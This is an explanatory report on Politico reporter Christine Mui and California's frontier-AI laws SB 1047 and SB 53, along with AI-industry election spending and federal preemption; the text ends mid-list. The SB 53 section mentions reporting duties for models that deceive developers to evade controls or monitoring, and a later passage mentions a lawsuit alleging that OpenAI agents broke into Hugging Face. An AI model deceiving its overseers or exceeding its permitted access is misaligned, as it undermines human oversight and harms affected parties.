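# Christine Mui's Politico reporting on California AI bills and tech politics

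## Who is Christine Mui, and what does she cover for Politico?

Christine Mui is a technology reporter at Politico, a US news organisation that covers politics and public policy. She has also written Morning Tech, Politico's technology policy newsletter. Since 2024, the California legislature has passed two bills on the most advanced AI systems, SB 1047 and SB 53, AI companies have begun to spend heavily on elections, and the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. Mui is one of several Politico reporters in Washington and California who cover these developments.

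### Career and Morning Tech

Little about her career is firmly documented. Fortune's author page, *Christine Mui*, lists a journalist of that name as an editorial intern in the summer of 2022. The page does not mention Politico, so only the name links the intern to the Politico reporter. The intern's last fifteen headlines, from late July to mid-August, are mostly personal finance and general news, including stories on remote workers who took $10,000 to move to Tulsa, a Starbucks employee whose firing led to a union walkout, and Colorado's decision to stop taxing diapers. A few touch on technology, including one on the teenager who tracked Elon Musk's jet and one on Wikipedia blocking new users from editing its page about recessions. None is about AI. If this is the same person, she started covering AI later. Her education and the date she joined Politico are unconfirmed.

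Morning Tech has changed writers several times. One earlier author, Cristiano Lima, left to write a similar newsletter at The Washington Post, according to *Cristiano Lima*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. Mallory Culhane became the main writer in February 2023. Chris Roush, a former professor of business journalism who reports on newsroom moves for the trade site Talking Biz News, noted that Culhane had been a digital producer at Politico since October 2021 and had already contributed to the newsletter. The next change with a known date came in 2025, when Roush (2025) announced on 24 October, in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*, that Katherine Long, an assistant editor, would take over the following week. He did not name the person Long was replacing.

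Mui was most plausibly the newsletter's author between those two appointments, but the exact months are unknown. Culhane wrote for Morning Tech before she ran it, and Mui may have done the same, so Mui's name on a single issue would not show that she was the main writer at the time.

### Washington, California and the paid service

Politico began as a Washington publication and came to California in 2015 with California Playbook, a state politics newsletter. Its editors later built a full newsroom around the newsletter. Joe Schatz and Matt Kaminski, then two of its top editors, told staff that they wanted Politico to become the leading publication on politics and policy in the state. They chose Julia Marsh, who had joined from the New York Post in 2021, to lead the expansion. In another staff memo, which Talking Biz News published, Politico promised more political and policy reporting in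 Sacramento and new coverage of Los Angeles.

Politico's Washington reporters follow Congress, the White House and the federal agencies, while its California reporters follow the legislature, the governor and the companies based in the state. AI policy spans both beats, because the same companies lobby in both capitals and a bill in one can cancel a law in the other. Politico therefore gave an editor, Emma Anderson, the job of connecting the two. She directs coverage of state policy on AI, social media and privacy, and helps coordinate AI reporting between Sacramento, Washington and Politico's other bureaus, according to *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor* (Roush, March 2025).

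Politico's coverage is also divided by who pays. Anyone can read its ordinary articles and sign up for many of its newsletters. Politico Pro gives paying subscribers who follow policy for work, such as lobbyists, company lawyers and officials, quicker and more detailed reporting on individual bills and rules. When Politico hired Eric He as its first legislative analysis reporter based in a state, it assigned him tech and data privacy bills, along with housing, energy, water and labour, according to the staff memo. The aim, according to the memo as quoted by Talking Biz News, was to give California subscribers "the same depth of legislative coverage" as those in Washington.

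A reporter for Politico's paid Pro service may write several short items on a bill's progress that only subscribers can see, and perhaps one longer article that everybody can read. The free articles therefore probably include only part of Mui's coverage, especially of a bill's slow committee stages.

### Which stories are hers

Mui's work is most easily confused with that of Politico colleagues who covered the same people and bills. Lara Korte and Dustin Gardiner wrote California Playbook in 2024, when SB 1047 was before the legislature. Gardiner had come from the San Francisco Chronicle, as had Chase DiFeliciantonio, whom Politico hired in 2025 to cover AI and automation policy in the state. *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California* (Roush, 2025) announced the appointment on 26 February. Any Politico story about an AI bill in Sacramento after that date could easily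 be his. Anderson, as editor, may also have shaped such stories without a byline.

Other news outlets often make the problem worse by crediting Politico without naming the reporter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates* attributes details of the company's new political committee only to Politico. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, also credited only Politico in its coverage of SB 1047. Politico had reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, may have had a political motive for opposing the bill, because its author, state senator Scott Wiener, might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected that account on air.

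By contrast, *Meta gives $65M to two super PACs to elect California state candidates*, in the technology news digest Ben's Bites, is credited to "Christine Mui / Politico", which is enough to treat the story as hers. When a credit names only the outlet, it is safer to say that Politico reported the story, even if the subject and date fit Mui. Guessing from her beat would too often credit her with work by Korte, Gardiner or DiFeliciantonio.

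The Meta story also suggests where her beat lies. It opens with record federal lobbying by large technology companies and stalled AI regulation in Washington, then turns to candidates for state office in California. One story is weak evidence for a whole beat, but this one clearly covers subjects from both of Politico's newsrooms.

### What a reporter's stories can show

Mui writes news stories about what people in politics are doing and why. Her stories are good evidence of which subjects she followed and whom she quoted, but not of what she thinks about the dangers of AI. An article about Meta's election spending shows that she and her editors thought the spending newsworthy, but a reporter could have written it whether they considered AI regulation urgent or foolish. She also only partly chooses her subjects, because editors assign stories and many depend on the legislative calendar.

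A reporter's choice of sources can tilt coverage even if she states no opinion. Reporters who cover a legislature talk mostly to lawmakers, their staff and lobbyists, who tend to describe a bill in terms of who backs it and who might block it. Readers could learn a lot about the fight but little about whether the bill would reduce any risk. Counting who is quoted in Mui's stories would test for this tilt, but it would not reveal her own position. A remark in her own voice, on a podcast or a panel, would be better evidence. Without one, her opinions on AI risk have to be left open.

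### Politico's own interests in AI

Politico has a financial tie to the industry Mui covers through its owner, Axel Springer, a German publisher that bought it in 2021. In December 2023 Axel Springer announced a licensing agreement under which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pays to use material from the group's publications, including Politico. The agreement lets ChatGPT summarise their articles with links to the originals and lets OpenAI train its models on their content.

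Politico is also suing another AI company, the Canadian language model developer Cohere. It filed the suit with more than a dozen other publishers in federal court in New York in February 2025. The publishers allege that Cohere copied their articles without permission to train its models and answer users' questions, and that its system sometimes attributed invented articles to them.

The agreement with OpenAI is the more relevant of the two to Mui's subjects. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have been heavily involved in promoting bills and ballot initiatives in California, often together with online safety groups, according to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026). Politico's reporters thus cover lobbying by a company that pays their owner. The owner's two interests also conflict, since a publisher gains both from good relations with a licensee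 and from a court victory over a company that took its work without paying. Neither tie shows that anyone altered a story, but readers should know of both when they read Politico on OpenAI, as they would want to know of a large advertiser.

### Frontier models, bills, preemption and super PACs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's lawmakers needed a definition that companies could apply to their own products, so they based it on the amount of computing used in training. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Under SB 1047, the training also had to cost more than $100 million. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses in later rounds of training as well as the first.

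A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and that model might then fall below the threshold. The concern behind SB 1047 was the capability itself. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons among the uses the bill was meant to prevent.

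SB stands for Senate Bill, which means the bill began in the Senate. California has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill goes first to committees that deal with its subject, which hear witnesses and can amend the text. If it would cost the state money, it also goes to an appropriations committee, which sets the more expensive bills aside and decides them in one batch, often with little public explanation. Bills often die or lose some of their contents at this stage. An ordinary bill then needs a majority of the Senate's full membership, 21 votes, before it goes through the same stages in the Assembly, where it needs 41. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote again.

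SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, was substantially amended on 15 August and passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to Bustamante, who follows media law for a Council of Europe database. The Senate then approved the amended version 30 to 9.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents SB 53 as a way to build public trust while still encouraging innovation. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so for more than four decades. The Assembly's 48 votes for SB 1047 were six short of that threshold. Most contested bills reach the governor at the end of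 the legislative session, so news about them is concentrated in August and September, and much of it concerns private attempts to persuade him.

Federal law can override a signed state law. This is called preemption, and it follows from the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress may write into a statute that states cannot regulate a given matter, or a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. A president cannot void a state's AI law by executive order and generally needs Congress or the courts to override it.

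The effect of a preemption bill depends on what replaces the state laws. The bill might set a national standard, stricter or weaker than California's. A moratorium, a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, could leave companies with no equivalent federal rule in the meantime. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would preempt nearly all state AI laws. Axios called it "essentially a wish list" for a bill that a divided Congress had yet to produce.

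Companies can try to influence the people who write these laws by lobbying them or by spending money on elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions and spend it on ads for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. The term comes from federal elections, but reporters also commonly use it for committees that spend independently on California state races, which are governed by the state's own rules.

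The ban on coordination applies to dealings with candidates, so a company can still set up, fund and run a committee. Meta did this in California, where two of its vice presidents for public policy became the committee's principal officers, the Washington Examiner reported. A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill may know which company is prepared to spend millions in the next election, even if no one from the company has discussed campaign plans with a candidate.

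## What did Mui report about California's frontier-AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53?

No known story on SB 1047 or SB 53 carries Mui's byline, though she may have covered the bills in Morning Tech or for Politico's paying subscribers. The stories that name a reporter are by her California colleagues. Lara Korte wrote about SB 1047 in California Playbook on 12 February 2024, five days after state senator Scott Wiener introduced it. DiFeliciantonio (2025) reconstructed the negotiations over SB 53 in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI*. Other outlets cite the remaining Politico stories below without naming a reporter, so Mui may have written some of them.

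### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 used the term "critical harms" for the weapons and cyberattacks it was meant to prevent. Cyberattacks, and crimes a model carried out autonomously, counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

SB 1047 applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered, if their model took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model.

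SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. Companies would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in his newsletter thezvi that most of these requirements amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

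The legal standard was more contentious than the paperwork. Early versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which critics thought no developer could honestly give. On 15 August 2024 Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. He also dropped the penalty of perjury and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Some critics still found the standard too demanding. Supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law.

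The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) explained that the amended bill required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's protocol. The bill also gave the work planned for the new agency, including updates to the computing threshold, to a nine-member board and the existing Government Operations Agency.

Opposition in the Senate grew despite these concessions, from one vote against the bill in May to nine in August.

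### The lobbying

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms people cause by using them, and they predicted it would hurt innovation and American competitiveness. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks.

Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run, but many build on models that larger companies release for free, and critics feared that the threat of liability would end those releases. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and co-founder of Creative Commons, thought it would help, because safer open models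 would attract more developers by making harm, and liability for it, less likely.

Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also publicly opposed the bill. So did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed it, as did Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI. More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, signed a statement supporting it. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. They were a small fraction of those companies' staff, but many were contradicting the public position of their current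 or former employer.

Anthropic was between the two camps. It had asked for substantial changes and got some of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) grouped Anthropic with Musk as a cautious supporter.

### What the polls asked

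Both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed widely. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found support among Californians rising from about 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour, 46% against and 26% neutral.

The institute's late-August question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The Chamber's question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. In the same question, the Chamber warned that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that businesses might leave California.

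The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because the cost threshold excluded almost every small start-up and the August amendments removed the new agency. The institute's question was closer to the bill, but it did not mention costs or objections. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, a co-sponsor, found 78% support among registered voters nationwide after it mentioned biological weapons and power grid failures. The polls suggest that people liked the idea of safety testing, but they are poor evidence of how many Californians would have supported SB 1047 after hearing both sides.

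### The veto

In his veto letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was being used in a high-risk setting.

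These objections imply different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more of them, but if the danger depends on the setting, it would leave many large models alone. Newsom preferred the second approach. Fortune reported that he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk environments, critical decisions and uses of sensitive data. That focus suits a hiring tool or a medical system, but it does less about a general-purpose model that somebody might misuse to design a weapon. In the same message, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California and that he had recently signed 17 other AI bills.

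Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations. He wrote on X that, with Congress paralysed, companies building extremely powerful technology would face "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Developers had made voluntary safety commitments, but no regulator could enforce them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draft principles for regulation. Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced SB 53 to both the vetoed bill and the group's work. In a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the senator presented SB 53 as a way to turn the safety commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, so that careful companies would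 not be at a disadvantage.

The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, but the text kept changing. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update key definitions by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that under the final bill, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. According to an abstract of DiFeliciantonio's article, large companies and venture capital groups got lawmakers to remove mandatory outside audits and raise the revenue threshold. The abstract also suggests that Newsom and Wiener moved quickly because elections were approaching.

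The final compromise included the revenue threshold. Politico reported that a late amendment let smaller companies disclose only high-level safety information. Lawmakers made this change partly at the industry's request, according to Gizmodo. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, concluded that the state had given up safety and liability provisions to pass the bill.

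Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers models based on the computing used to train them, regardless of where people use them. This was the feature Newsom had criticised most in SB 1047, so his stated objections cannot fully explain why he vetoed that bill and signed SB 53. The bills differed most in their obligations, since SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks and leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for harm.

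### What developers must do under SB 53

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

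Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, how they reduce them and how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. They must follow the framework and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

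Developers below the revenue line have fewer duties. When they release a frontier model, they must publish basic information about it, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Like large developers, they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Legislature analysis.

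Critics consider the definition of an incident too narrow. The San Francisco Public Press argued that late amendments turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation", because companies need not report a dangerous event until somebody has been hurt or suffered huge losses. That is largely true, since theft of a model's weights and loss of control of it count only if they result in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody has been harmed, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

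SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes a false statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

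Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law's value lies in the evidence that disclosure will generate. A regulator who can compare several companies' frameworks and incident reports can better write specific rules later. But this works only if the companies, which write these documents, make them candid and detailed.

### One developer under both texts

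Suppose a start-up spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has just begun to sell access to the model and earns $200 million a year. The model exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds, but the company's revenue is well below SB 53's threshold.

| | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training and send it to the attorney general | Not required |
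| Shutdown | Be able to shut down models under its control | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| At release | Assess the risks and submit a statement of compliance | Publish basic information about the model |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
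| Civil penalty | Up to $15 million for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, and $45 million for later ones | None, because the penalties apply only to large developers |

The penalties in the SB 1047 column are 10% and 30% of the cost of the computing used in training. Under SB 53, the start-up would still have to report incidents, but the attorney general could not seek the law's civil penalties if it didn't. Its model could be just as capable as one from a company with ten times the revenue. The exemption protects young companies from compliance costs, but it also means that well-funded developers with very little revenue have the fewest obligations under the law.

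### How the companies' positions changed

Anthropic cautiously approved of SB 1047, then formally endorsed SB 53 days before the legislature passed it. Amodei told Politico that the bill required companies to disclose their plans and tests and to tell the truth about them.

Meta and OpenAI also softened, but mostly after Newsom had signed SB 53. Meta then called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonisation with the federal government. Tech Policy Press, citing Politico, noted that neither had openly championed the bill. Trade groups that some of the same companies belong to and help fund, including the Chamber of Progress, continued to oppose it.

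Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, argued that companies following federal or international guidelines should be exempt from California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the company's claim to want harmonised rules disingenuous, since it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. Politico had reported in mid-August 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, The New Republic reported.

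The content of the bills explains the shift more easily than a change in the developers' views does. The big developers already published safety policies, so SB 53 required little more of them, and it contained none of the liability provisions they had opposed in 2024.

### Since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A week later, in his State of the State address, Newsom called it "a template for the nation" and boasted that New York had adopted California's approach, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Outsiders still can't easily judge how well the law works. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports, but these duties don't begin until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

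In 2026 lawmakers returned to the outside audits they had left out of SB 53. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described two linked bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems. Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to designate and oversee independent verification organisations, which have the expertise to evaluate AI risks. The agency must set the criteria for them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. The two laws regulate auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor every year.

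The audit laws were part of a much larger package. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explained in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the legislature also passed bills on chatbots, advertising and health care, and one that would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to a Los Angeles Times report that month, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards foreseeably led to a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It is unconfirmed whether the suit relies on SB 53. Inadequate safeguards alone do not violate that law, so a claim under it would need something more specific, such as OpenAI breaching its own framework or failing to report an incident.

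Attorney General Rob Bonta is also seeking new powers. He and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 limited how fast companies could improve their models.

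## What did Mui report about AI money in elections and federal limits on state AI laws?

Mui's clearest contribution is her story on Meta's political spending. According to the summary in Ben's Bites, Meta had given $65 million to two super PACs to elect California state candidates of any party whom it considered supportive of AI and the technology industry. In June 2026 she discussed technology money in elections on KQED's podcast Political Breakdown. KQED's summary of the episode, *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*, calls her Politico's Silicon Valley reporter. No story by her has turned up on federal preemption of state AI laws or on technology executives' and investors' move towards Donald Trump.

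### Meta's super PACs

Politico first reported Meta's California super PAC on 26 August 2025, but the story's author is unconfirmed. Meta confirmed the plan the same day, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (2025). The committee was called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and Politico put Meta's initial investment at tens of millions of dollars.

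Meta said that California's technology companies had an outsized effect on American growth, jobs and competitiveness, and that the state's approach to regulation put this at risk. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* noted that legislators had introduced more than 50 AI-related bills that year.

Critics charged that Meta had timed the announcement to intimidate lawmakers, who had less than three weeks left in their session and had not yet taken their final votes on SB 53. The timing is consistent with that charge, but a company preparing for the November 2026 election also had ordinary reasons to start more than a year ahead. Lawmakers passed SB 53 anyway. If the money had any influence, it was more likely on the late amendments that eased the bill's requirements, but no evidence connects those amendments to the super PAC.

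By February 2026 Meta had gone from a plan to actual contributions. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), dated 2 February, names the second committee as the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta had set it up for state races across the country, so the $65 million was probably not all for California. The figure is the amount Meta gave the committees, not the amount they had spent on candidates.

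Meta promises on its political engagement page that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". The super PACs do not necessarily break that promise, because a company doesn't need to bargain with a politician if it can pick candidates who already agree with it and help them win.

### Leading the Future and its opponents

Another group, Leading the Future, had announced itself the day before Politico's story on Meta. This network of super PACs and non-profits began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Its non-profits can spend on politics without naming their donors. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reported that the group planned to elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale" and expected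 it to be one of the biggest spenders in congressional elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, described it as a push against both tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them.

The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this approach, spending heavily on elections and lobbying to ward off strict regulation. AI donors are following its model closely, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. The total includes donors on both sides of the regulation debate, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not measure how much the industry spent opposing regulation.

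The main group on the other side is Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI safeguards and works with two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave it $20 million. A spokesman said Anthropic had restricted the gift to educating the public about AI policy, according to a mid-2026 article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for public education leaves the group more of its other money for elections. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and the public knows of this gift because Anthropic announced it.

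In July 2026, Public First Action also started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. Republicans have led the efforts to preempt state AI laws, but many of them also dislike federal interference with the states, so divisions within the party could defeat a preemption bill.

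Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Her view is a useful reminder that both sides have business interests. Anthropic would have to follow the rules it supports, but it might still gain from them if its rivals found compliance harder. Commercial interest and real concern about safety could both lead the company to support the same bill, and its donations do not show which matters more.

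### What the groups raised and spent

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Such announcements can include pledges and money held by affiliated non-profits, so federal filings are a more reliable guide to what a super PAC has. In April 2026, filings showed that Leading the Future's super PAC had more than $51 million on hand. Its latest donations included $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

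Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Its affiliated super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races in states including North Carolina, Texas and Utah by about 22 June, according to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles campaign filings. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) included that count and also reported that Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were jointly backing another.

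*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), reported from Arizona in August, found that the groups had also moved into state races. These races matter to AI companies because state legislatures have passed most of the laws the companies object to. State races also usually cost less than races for Congress, so the same money goes further.

### How the backed candidates fared

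The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's law on frontier models, which made him an obvious target. Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him. Groups that favour regulation, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had no heavy spending from AI companies behind him. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sides that he would not take his cues from either of them.

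Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but did not gain an ally. The result may still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, since they have seen the opposition a sponsor can face when running for higher office. But Bores lost even though more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him, so the race is poor evidence that spending decides elections. Voters may have distrusted him because he was at the centre of a fight between AI companies.

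California's primary went badly for technology donors too. Many of them wanted Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José and a former technology executive, to succeed Newsom as governor. One investor called him "the only sane" Democrat in the race. Nguyễn (2026), in *Silicon Valley sees only one ‘sane’ Democrat running for governor*, reported for the Associated Press that committees backing Mahan had raised more than $25 million by early May, partly from technology donors. He finished sixth in a primary where candidates of all parties share one ballot and only the top two advance.

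Some of the donors then turned to Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, and Evan Spiegel, a co-founder of Snap, each gave his campaign the legal maximum of $39,200 on 26 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026). Matching the $25 million that Mahan's outside supporters had raised would take about 640 such contributions, which is why independent committees matter so much to wealthy donors.

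KQED concluded that most of the California candidates technology donors preferred had lost, and it took this as a sign of growing hostility to the industry. It also concluded that super PACs with technology money had won some notable races. KQED did not attribute these conclusions to Mui. The losses are only weak evidence of hostility, because voters in a crowded race for governor had many other reasons to choose someone else.

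By the autumn, candidates had reason to worry about taking the industry's money. On 7 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance had begun campaigning against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Three weeks later, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

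The number of the groups' candidates who won on 3 November is unconfirmed. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. This change of control will affect preemption more than any single race, but it does not show that voters based their choices on AI.

### The moratorium in Congress

The industry's main federal goal has been to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcement. Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The procedure excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget, so senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States that wanted certain funds would have had to stop enforcing many of their AI laws.

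Some Republicans objected that the moratorium would cancel state laws protecting children and artists. A late compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some of those laws, but it collapsed within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was narrower than the margin suggests, because even the moratorium's leading supporter, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

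Supporters of preemption kept trying after that, and in September Republicans held a hearing on what they called the "Californication" of AI, meaning the spread of California's rules to the rest of the country. Newsom's office responded with a press release, *Californication of AI?* (2025), which argued that the state's technology industry was thriving under its laws. Later that year Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the idea. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reported that the failed efforts in Congress were led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

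### What Trump's order can and cannot do

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose access to some broadband funds. The order also asked two federal regulators to consider steps that might override state rules, and directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

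A president can give these instructions because they are addressed to the federal government's own staff. But the order leaves SB 53 and other state laws in force, and each part of it depends on powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department can argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states, conflicts with a federal statute or violates free speech. A judge decides. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states.
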